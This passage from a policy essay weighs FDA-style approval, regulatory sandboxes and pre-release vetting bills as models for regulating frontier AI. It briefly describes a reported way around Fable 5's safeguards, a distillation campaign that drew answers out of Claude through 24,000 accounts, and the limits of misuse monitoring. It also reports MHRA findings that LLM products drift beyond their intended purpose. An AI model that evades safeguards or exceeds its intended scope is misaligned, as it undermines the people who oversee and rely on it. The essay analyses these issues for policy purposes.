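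The objection is much stronger on benefits. The FDA weighs a product's benefits against its risks, and the benefits of a general-purpose model depend on what each person does with it. AI Now's researchers want regulators to check that AI products are effective as well as safe. Checking effectiveness seems feasible for a tool that screens job applicants but nearly impossible for the model it is built on. In practice, approving a frontier model would mean checking for a few dangers, which is one reason the FAA may be the better comparison. The FAA certifies that an aircraft is fit to fly without judging whether each trip is worthwhile.

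### Who holds the evidence

Drug companies run their own trials, but the FDA sets the rules and its inspectors can demand the records. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that AI companies mostly judge the safety of their own models. The Ada Lovelace Institute expects that a regulator would also rely on the industry for expertise and could become too close to it.

However, outsiders can learn more about a model than about most devices, because anyone with an account can test it. Government bodies in the United States and Britain and several private groups tested Fable 5's safeguards before release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns about the model with the White House days after its release. In the Philips case, only the company could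 read the complaint files that contained the pattern.

The developer still knows things no outside tester can discover, including how it trained the model and what millions of customers do with it. It can also use a model internally without releasing it, which *Certified Safe* lists as another main obstacle. The FDA can safely build its system around the moment of sale because a pacemaker in a warehouse harms nobody, but a model that its developer uses to write code or run experiments could cause harm before any customer has seen it.

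### Whether a product can be withdrawn

A developer that hosts a model runs it on its own servers and gives customers access over the internet. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a less restricted version for vetted organisations. Anthropic saw no way to comply except by disabling both models for everyone, and announced the same day that it was doing so. By comparison, the FDA took four years to withdraw Makena after its trial had failed.

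The quick withdrawal showed that a regulator of hosted models needs clear grounds for withdrawing them more than it needs faster ways to do so. Anthropic protested that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the safeguards, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new models. Just Security reported that allied governments that had been using Mythos to find security flaws lost access along with everyone else. Philips' customers with sleep apnoea had a similar problem when the company told them to stop using their machines. Fable 5 was back by mid-July with tighter safeguards, but according to Londoño, Anthropic had to negotiate its return in private.

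None of this helps once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model. People can copy the weights at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies, as Fast Company's *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug* emphasises. A regulator can therefore only make its decision about these models before they are released.

The same essay points out that hosting also protects imperfectly. Three Chinese companies used 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models so they could train their own models on the answers. Switching off the original model would not remove abilities that another model had already acquired.

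The essay also argues that there would be too many developers to regulate, because capable models are cheap to build or adapt. *Certified Safe* disagrees because training the most capable models already cost more than $100 million each in 2024. Both claims can be true, since a regulator could keep track of the few companies at the frontier but not of everyone who later copies or imitates their work.

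### Who gets hurt

A faulty hip implant harms the patient, who at least had a chance to discuss the risks with a surgeon. AI Now's researchers stress that the people who buy an AI system are often not the people it affects. An employer, for example, chooses the software that rejects a job applicant. When someone deliberately misuses a model, as in a cyberattack, the victims have no say at all in which model is used.

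Doctors and insurers can refuse to prescribe or pay for a poor drug, and many Australian surgeons turned away from the ASR hip before the regulator acted. This safeguard has worked for medical products, but it doesn't stop people from misusing AI. Businesses may drop a model that makes costly mistakes, but an attacker has no reason to give up one that helps with attacks. Victims may not learn that a model was involved, so they can't report the incident or sue. The argument for checking before release is therefore stronger for harms like these than for most devices.

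But the benefits spread as well, and so does the harm from delay. Thierer and Chilson give the example of propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. They cite estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year, and argue that delaying a frontier model could slow progress throughout the economy.

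The harm a delay does depends on what people can use in the meantime. A patient waiting for the first drug of its kind may have no treatment, while someone waiting a month for the next frontier model still has the previous one, which is often only a few months old. The delay could do much more harm if the new model were a great advance or if the review took much longer.

### Records of use

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can count both the failures it detects and the total number of uses. Few medical devices allow such a count, and the FDA's incident reports don't include the total number of uses.

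The records don't last long, however. For Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule that it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, and acknowledged that the rule was unpopular. OpenAI also keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but approved customers can have nothing kept, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a reference page on that model. If a regulator first heard of a problem 458 days after release, the typical interval for recalled AI devices, the logs from the first 14 months would be gone.

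Finding the failures is also hard. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model each day, and ten of them involve a serious attempt at misuse. If a monitoring program catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, reviewers would face about 10,000 flagged conversations a day, and only nine of them would be real attempts. Logs also don't show what a person did with the answer. If the weights are public, there may be no logs, because people can run the model on their own computers.

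### How fast developers replace models

Faults in medical products often take years to appear, while developers now replace frontier AI models within months. The release dates for Anthropic's models come from Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The dates for OpenAI's models come from Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

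| Model | Successor | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 69 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 75 |

The average gap between new versions is 76 days. At that rate, a developer would release several in the time the FDA's processes usually take.

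| Interval in the FDA's record | Days | Divided by 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit for a decision on a 510(k) application | 90 | 1.2 |
| Median time to recall, AI devices | 458 | 6.0 |
| Median time to a serious recall, high-risk treatment devices | 950 (2.6 years) | 12.5 |
| Median time from accelerated to full approval, cancer drugs | 1,132 (3.1 years) | 14.9 |

By the time half of the serious recalls of high-risk devices had happened, a frontier model would have had 12 successors. Some of those successors would be modest updates, more like a revised pacemaker than a new kind of implant. The figure of 12 also rests on a small sample, three gaps between releases at two companies. But the retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* imply even shorter gaps, of 42 to 70 days, between the five versions of Opus released from February to September.

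Developers usually keep an old model available for a while after replacing it. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 after 365 days and Sonnet 4.5 after 427, which fits Thierer and Chilson's remark that models come and go in 10 to 15 months. Both periods are shorter than 458 days, so if faults in these models took as long to emerge as faults in recalled AI devices, more than half would emerge after the model was retired.

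That is probably too pessimistic, because many faults appear sooner when a product is used more. If a fault occurs once in a million uses, software that analyses 10,000 scans a day would produce one case every 100 days on average. A chatbot with 10 million conversations a day would produce about ten cases on its first day, though someone would still have to notice them. Heavy use does less to reveal harms that build up slowly, such as a person's growing dependence on a chatbot.

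### What a study could show after the model is replaced

Suppose a regulator allows a model's release on condition that the developer studies its effects for six months, the median follow-up for breakthrough treatments. When the study ends, the model will probably still be available, though it will have two successors. A study as long as a typical confirmatory drug trial would end about two years after the model was retired. That would be too late to protect the model's users, though the result could still be useful for other reasons.

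Some people may still be using the model. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, and published weights never expire. Distributors can also withdraw a model before its developer does. GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop Opus 4.6 from most of its Copilot coding service on 1 September, about seven months after release, although Anthropic had promised to keep the model until at least February 2027.

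A new AI model may have the same fault as the model it replaces, much as some 510(k) devices probably inherited flaws from their predicates. Checking for the fault is far easier with software. If a study finds 500 requests that lead the old model to give dangerous answers, testers can put the same requests to the new one within hours, whereas checking a new hip implant takes new patients and years of follow-up.

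The study would also show how accurate the tests before release were. If those tests suggested that one in 100,000 dangerous requests would get past the safeguards, and the study found that one in 20,000 did, the tests would have underestimated the rate by a factor of five. The regulator could allow for that when the developer submits its next model. A developer that releases a model every 76 days would supply nearly five such comparisons a year. Surrogate endpoints for drugs rarely get checked so often. The comparisons would not be fully independent, since one company's models tend to resemble each other, and errors found in earlier tests might not predict the error for a radically new model.

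Recruiting for a randomised study should also be easier than it was for Makena. A developer that hosts two versions can assign consenting users to one or the other, and nobody has to accept a placebo. Keeping the old version available for comparison is harder. Anthropic admits that researchers lose access when it retires a model. But it has promised to preserve the weights, so a regulator could require continued access for approved studies.

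This suggests that the duty to finish a study should attach to the developer and its line of models, not to a single version. Otherwise the developer could escape the duty by replacing the model, as makers of pelvic mesh escaped section 522 orders by withdrawing their products.

### Which lessons carry over

How well the FDA's lessons apply depends heavily on whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights.

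| Lesson from medical products | Hosted models | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Start promised studies before approval | Stronger, because a version may last only a year | Stronger, because the developer soon loses sight of how people use the model |
| Don't let the maker alone decide which incidents count | Holds, and logs make outside checks possible | Holds, but the maker may have little to report |
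| Expect withdrawal to take years | Fails, because the developer can switch the model off in a day | Stronger, because withdrawal is impossible |
| Check new products for inherited faults | Holds, and checking is cheap | Holds, and extends to copies that others have modified |
| Publish results so that buyers can avoid bad products | Holds for ordinary faults, fails for misuse | Holds for ordinary faults, fails for misuse |

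Of the FDA's practices, approving a product and then waiting years for proof is the least suited to AI. For a hosted model, a short study with quick access to logs would be more useful. For a model whose weights will be published, most of the evidence has to come before release, and the argument for a strict approval requirement is strongest when such a model could do serious harm. AI Now's researchers are probably right that the full FDA method, including proof of benefit, should apply to AI applications in fields such as medicine or hiring.

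The lesson about staffing applies to every kind of AI model. The FDA often can't check whether recalls are working, and an AI regulator would have a new version from each leading developer to deal with every few months. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants funding on the scale of aviation or nuclear safety, citing Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. The institute would raise part of the money from large developers. AI Now's researchers warn that fees have given drug companies leverage over the FDA, which has to account to them regularly for its budget. Australia's joint registry has a safer arrangement, with funding that keeps implant makers away from the data.

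## AI regulatory sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes let firms try out products for a limited time under official supervision. They are easier to set up than an FDA for AI, and several already exist. In some sandboxes, the firm gets advice and a place to test, but the law applies as usual. In others, officials agree not to enforce certain rules, so the firm can serve real customers without the approval or evidence it would otherwise need. The second kind resembles accelerated approval of drugs, because people use the product first and the evidence is supposed to follow.

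### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill for a federal waiver programme on 10 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), S. 2750, would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in charge of the programme. A firm could request a waiver from almost any federal agency's rules or guidance, including rules that Congress told the agency to write, but statutes would still apply. The rules need not be about AI, and any product that uses AI "in whole or in part" could qualify.

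The applicant must have a business in the United States or plan to set one up. It must name each rule it wants waived and explain why, disclose any criminal convictions of its senior managers, and describe the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. It must also explain why the benefits outweigh the risks, but the bill doesn't require test results, and the benefits can include new jobs or the firm's own efficiency.

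The applicant has to consider health and safety risks, unfair or deceptive practices, and economic damage, but the list omits privacy and discrimination. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which might not cover software that wrongly refuses people loans.

Under the bill, OSTP has 14 days to pass the application to the agency whose rule is at stake. The agency then has 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If the agency misses the deadline, the director of OSTP must presume that it doesn't object and may go ahead. A shortage of staff at the agency would therefore help the applicant, whereas a late review at the FDA keeps a device off the market.

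An agency's failure to reply could also weaken the conditions on the waiver. The firm must sign an agreement on how it will reduce the risks the agency listed in its decision and must warn customers about them, but an agency that never replied will have listed no risks.

If the agency refuses, the firm can appeal to the director, who has 60 days to decide whether the firm has answered the agency's concerns and can then grant the waiver. The director can also propose a waiver that no firm has requested. If an agency refused that proposal, the director would both answer the agency's concerns and judge whether the answer was good enough.

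The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, warned that the bill could let the White House "unilaterally exempt AI companies from nearly any federal regulation". The text comes close to allowing that. The head of the agency also has to sign the agreement with the firm, which may act as a check, but the bill doesn't settle what happens if an overruled agency head won't sign.

A waiver lasts two years, and the firm can renew it four times, for up to ten years in total. The director "shall" renew it unless circumstances have materially changed or the firm has broken its agreement and can't fix the breach. While the waiver lasts, no agency can fine or prosecute the firm for breaking the waived rules, as long as the firm keeps to the agreement. Customers keep any existing right to sue for actual damages.

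The firm must report any incident that harms a customer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice within 72 hours of the incident. Device makers generally have 30 days after learning of an event. The firm must also send OSTP a report after 40 days, another soon after the waiver's halfway point and a third shortly before the waiver ends. These reports cover the number of customers, any harm to them and any risks the firm had not foreseen.

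The bill would also allow temporary waivers to lead to permanent repeal. Every May, the director would send Congress a message listing rules to amend or repeal because firms had operated safely without them. The director could also list any rule for repeal "for any reason", whether or not a firm had tested a product without it. The message would have to explain why every waived rule should be changed, and why rules that agencies had refused to waive should be changed too. Congress would still have to vote, but under a faster procedure. A House committee would have ten legislative days to consider the proposal, the full House would have two hours to debate it, and senators could not debate whether to take it up.

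The SANDBOX Act was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page *SANDBOX Act*, and it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first. The CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about digital assets, contains a similar proposal to set up "AI Innovation Labs" for financial firms. Seventy-eight civil rights, labour and consumer groups asked Senate leaders to remove that proposal on 3 August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

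### The European model

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it may share with other states. In the text adopted in 2024, a sandbox is a place to develop and test AI systems before sale, under a plan agreed with the authorities. Officials supervise the tests and can suspend them, temporarily or permanently, if they find a significant risk and no effective way to reduce it.

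At the end of a firm's time in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and the results. The firm can use the report to help show that its product complies with the AI Act, but the public sees it only if both the firm and the authority agree.

Participants remain liable for damage they cause to others, but authorities can't fine them under the AI Act as long as they follow the plan and the official guidance in good faith. The European model therefore relaxes enforcement somewhat while keeping the rules in place.

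Member states were supposed to have their sandboxes running by 2 August 2026. The EU moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, the law firm VdA reports. According to Cooley, another law firm, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. If a state opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, firms will have only four months to learn from it before they must comply.

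### Utah, the UK and the FDA

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only with the consent of the agency that regulates the industry. Under the SANDBOX Act, by contrast, OSTP could overrule the agency.

JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes three agreements, including one with ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers, and one with Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions. ElizaChat must have a procedure for referring severe cases to trusted adults, and it gets 30 days to fix the problem if the app strays into conversations that require a therapist's licence, according to Digital Policy Alert.

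The third agreement lets Doctronic's AI renew routine prescriptions. The programme began in December 2025, and Utah called it the first state-approved scheme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions (Deseret News, 2026).

*Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, from the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, promises continuous monitoring and checks by independent experts. Utah's 2024 law also requires the office to report to legislators every year on the sandbox's findings and outcomes. Utah does not seem to have published figures yet on how often Doctronic's AI wrongly renews a prescription, or on how patients have fared.

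Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock to find out where medical device law fits AI badly. The Airlock doesn't waive any rules. It tested four products in its pilot and seven in its second phase, which drew 51 applications. The seven included Tortus, which writes up doctors' conversations with patients, and Eye2Gene, which helps detect genetic eye disease. Some products went through workshops only. For the others, even "real-world" testing used old or synthetic data and stayed separate from patients' care, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

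The Airlock's findings are mostly about how AI products change in use. Without active safeguards, products built on large language models may begin to do things outside their intended purpose. For example, a note-taking tool might start suggesting diagnoses. People who check an AI's work may also become less careful as they get used to it being right. The MHRA concluded that controlled tests don't reproduce real use well enough, and that companies should plan their monitoring from the start.

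The FDA's TEMPO pilot gives companies much more freedom. Officials can choose not to enforce the requirement for authorisation before sale, and possibly rules on informed consent and ethics review. In return, the company collects data on how its device performs in real use and is expected to apply for authorisation later. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits the scheme to American manufacturers and to devices without the potential for serious risk. Patients must be supervised by a clinician and have one of the listed chronic conditions, such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain or depression. The FDA plans to admit up to about 40 companies.

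By 21 August 2026 it had chosen four, listed in Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*:

| Company | Product | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose tracking with AI advice, for people with or at risk of diabetes | Not reported |
| SonderMind | Phone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety | Not reported |
| Limbic | Voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy | Yes |
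| Cadence Solutions | Tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication | Yes |

No device that uses generative AI had passed an ordinary FDA review by September 2026, so patients may first get the technology through TEMPO. When the agency announced Dexcom's place in July, it said that it had not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot work for the uses being tested (FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026)). *Staying on TEMPO*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that the agency has also not specified how much evidence a company needs to join the pilot. Excluding devices that pose a serious risk is an important safeguard, but its value will depend on how strictly officials apply it. For example, a voice agent that misses signs of suicidal thinking in a depressed patient could do serious harm.

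### What evaluations have measured

In the best-known sandbox, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016, firms test financial products on real customers. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a Bank for International Settlements paper, found that firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and that their chance of raising any rose by about half. Investors may have learned that the products were good, or they may just have expected fewer problems with the regulator. The amount of capital a firm raises doesn't measure whether its customers were better or worse off.

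The independent evaluation of the AI Airlock's second phase also concentrated on the programme itself. The research agency Woodnewton surveyed and interviewed participants, observed some of the activities and asked patients for their views on AI in healthcare. Participants were very satisfied and said that regulators, companies and clinicians could talk openly. Their most consistent complaint was that the programme had not yet produced clear guidance. Technical experts also thought testing should last six to 12 months instead of roughly five.

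Woodnewton's evaluation, as the MHRA describes it, did not measure harm to patients. That is reasonable, because the Airlock kept its products out of patients' care, but it means the Airlock's good reviews are not evidence that waiving rules is safe.

TEMPO could provide better evidence. The FDA suggests that applicants propose performance goals, a statistical plan for analysing patients' outcomes and regular reports on adverse events, for example every six months. But it doesn't mention a control group. Blood pressure often falls after an unusually high reading even without treatment, so a company that only compares patients' readings before and after they use its device may overestimate the benefit.

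### How the two models handle the FDA's six failures

Under the SANDBOX Act, a product could reach the public on even less evidence than the ProteGen mesh, whose maker reported bench tests. The agency could ask for data, but the waiver could go ahead without any if the agency did not reply in time. In an EU sandbox, testing comes before sale, and a product that leaves the sandbox must still meet the AI Act's normal requirements.

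Neither model guarantees a finished study of how users fare. The American bill sets dates for a firm's progress reports but requires studies in them only "if applicable". The European exit report covers the product's time in the sandbox, before it has been widely used. The EU separately requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and it will have to enforce that requirement to avoid the delays seen at the FDA.

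The bill's 72-hour reporting deadline applies only to incidents that have already caused harm, deception or damage. Unlike the FDA's reporting rules, it leaves out dangerous malfunctions that haven't hurt anyone yet, so it would probably not have covered the early complaints Philips received about crumbling foam. The firm would also be the first to decide whether an incident counted. OSTP could ask to see its records, but someone there would need a reason to ask. European officials should see problems sooner because they supervise the tests directly, although they too will depend more on the company once its product is on sale.

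The bill puts the burden on whoever wants to end a waiver, because the director must normally renew it when its two years are up. This weakens the advantage that a waiver should have over a drug approval, which has no expiry date. Between renewals, the director can revoke a waiver only if the firm has broken its agreement, and must first give the firm at least 30 days to fix the breach. A firm that complied with its agreement could therefore keep its waiver until renewal, even if its product did more harm than anyone expected. European authorities would be able to suspend tests because of risk alone, although most of the sandboxes where they could do so probably don't exist yet.

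The American bill could also repeat the problem of inherited faults. Once an agency or the director has approved a waiver that the director proposed, other firms can apply to use it. Each must sign its own agreement, but the bill doesn't clearly require a new review of each product's risks. This is a little like citing a predicate, except that the later product need not resemble an earlier one. Europe has a milder version of the problem, because a favourable exit report could make later assessors less likely to notice a fault that the sandbox missed.

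Both models protect the right to sue better than premarket approval does, because the SANDBOX Act preserves customers' claims for actual damages and the EU keeps participants liable. Johnson's objection to combining faster access with protection from lawsuits therefore largely does not apply here. A waiver could still weaken a claim that would have relied on the firm's breach of the waived rule. Customers may also not realise that they are using a product that is still being tested, because the firm can meet its duty to tell them with a notice on a website.

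### A study that starts a year late

In a hypothetical example, a company gets a two-year waiver for an AI service that advises people on their medicines. In return, it must immediately start an 18-month study of how users fare. The service has 100,000 users a year, and one in 500 of them, or 200 people a year, suffers harm that the waived rule would have prevented. That is too few for anyone to notice without the study.

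| | Study starts on time | Study starts a year late |
|---|---|---|
| Start of study | Month 0 | Month 12 |
| Results | Month 18 | Month 30 |
| First renewal, month 24 | Director has the results | Director has no results |
| Next renewal | Not needed | Month 48 |
| People harmed by the time the waiver ends | 400 | 800 |

If the study starts on time, the director can treat bad results as a material change and refuse to renew the waiver. If it starts late, the director has no results to consider in month 24 and must renew. The delay broke the company's agreement, but starting the study corrected the breach, so it is no longer a reason to refuse. The results arrive six months later, and the waiver can then run for another 18 months unless the company breaks the agreement again or stops voluntarily.

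Congress might also repeal the waived rule before the results are known. The director would send Congress at least two of the annual lists of rules to repeal during the first 30 months, and could include the waived rule in any of them.

A year's delay is plausible, since many confirmatory drug trials have run at least that late. An agency could prevent the problem by making the waiver start only once the study has enrolled its first users and end if the results are late. The bill would probably allow such terms, but it doesn't require them.

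### The supporters' reply

Supporters argue that a sandbox lets officials learn from real use, and that a waiver affects only the rules it names. Cruz told a hearing that a sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe" within "guardrails for safety and accountability", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, the chip designer Arm said a transparent waiver process would reduce the uncertainty that slows innovation.

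They are largely right that other law would stay in force. The bill leaves in place all statutes and any rule that a waiver doesn't name. But Congress often writes a general duty into a statute and leaves the details to an agency's rules, so a firm excused from those rules may face only a vague duty that is hard to enforce. The waiver would also reach further than TEMPO, which accepts only devices without the potential for serious risk. The SANDBOX Act would allow serious risks if someone judges that the benefits outweigh them.

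Their claim about evidence is weaker. The bill would produce some useful data, because firms must report any harm to customers and the number of customers, a figure the FDA's incident reports lack. OSTP would also have to report to Congress each year on benefits and harms. But firms would supply most of this information, and the bill doesn't require a comparison group or an independent evaluation. None of its four stated purposes (developing AI, expanding economic opportunities, creating jobs and encouraging innovation) is to find out whether a rule protects people.

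The data would be least adequate for deciding whether to repeal a rule. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill would not repeal anything by itself, because Congress would have the final say. But the firms that ask for waivers may be unusually careful, and they would know officials were watching. If a few such firms operate safely without a rule for two years, that is weak evidence that other firms would too.

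## Vetting frontier models before release

Congress has not passed the SANDBOX Act or any law on approving AI models. But in 2026 the White House began to influence when the most capable models reached the public, and members of Congress proposed several ways to give pre-release reviews a legal basis.

### What the government did in 2026

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary review in which developers would show officials new models about 30 days before release. The order said it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

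Ten days later the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which led Anthropic to switch off both models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limited preview, and Sam Altman called this "bad news". Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models but declined to publish it.

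The White House has since moved into monitoring as well. Its Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and assigned the official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By early December the group had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

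### A licence without published criteria

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, since the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Londoño's complaint about unknown safety standards also suggests a licensing system.

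A company that applies to the FDA also depends on officials' judgement. But the legal standard is public, the agency publishes guidance on how to meet it, and Makena's manufacturer got a hearing before the FDA withdrew the drug's approval. In the summer of 2026, AI developers had no such standard, guidance or hearings.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The centre imagines officials letting the Republican National Committee, as a "trusted partner", use a new model before an election while the Democrats wait. It also notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk". The centre doesn't prove that this dispute influenced the export controls, but outsiders can't rule it out without published reasons.

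The government's case is mainly that it had to act quickly. Attackers can misuse a model on the day it is released, and officials used export law because Congress had not given them a power designed for holding back dangerous models. The reviews have also been fairly quick, and publishing the exact tests could help people evade the tests. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that presidents may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily.

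These are good reasons to act quickly and keep test questions secret, but they don't explain why the government can't say what result would fail a model, justify its decisions in writing, or let a developer appeal.

### Three bills and Amodei's plan

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. His co-sponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill would not make developers wait for approval. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), instead gives them duties that increase with their size:

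- **Every developer of a frontier model** must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any risk assessments by the time it is released, and must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They need an independent audit every year.
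- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire a verifier licensed by the department, which reports on their safety measures at least every six months.

The verifier must judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The verifier's judgment resembles the FDA's weighing of benefits and risks, which is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because licensed verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes, while standards written into law would soon be outdated.

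The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and that the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This process would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

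Trahan published a revised bill in November. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The revision sets a federal minimum instead and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Obernolte had not signed on to the revision by early December.

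Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would put the administration's existing practice into law. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations to do the checking. Schiff had argued in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

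The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the bill on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

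The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require people to oversee the work. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Jacobs said that under these rules, safety would never depend on "a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

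The secretary's emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. At the recent average of 76 days between versions, a developer could release about seven versions in that time.

In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. When a model is much stronger than earlier ones, the developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next model.

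That wait addresses the risks of internal use, which have no counterpart in the FDA's system. The SAFE AI draft calls for testing before internal use. FRONTIER's July text is weaker here. It requires the verifier to consider internal use and large developers to send the government a summary of the risks every three months, by which time a developer may have built another version.

### Duties already in force

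California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and developers of any size to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives the state no power to block a model before release or withdraw it afterward.

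New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks, even though the politics of AI regulation have shifted. California may soon go further, since in November officials there proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs.

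The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones don't need permission to release them, but they must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

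### How the regimes compare

The columns below follow the six failures in the FDA's record. The entries for FRONTIER describe the July text. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues don't cover in their comparison of the bills.

| Regime | Evidence before release | Duties afterwards | Who holds incident data | Power to correct or withdraw | Successor models | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
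| White House practice | Preview for officials; criteria unpublished | Outside auditors | Developer; reporting system planned | Export controls | Case by case | Existing law |
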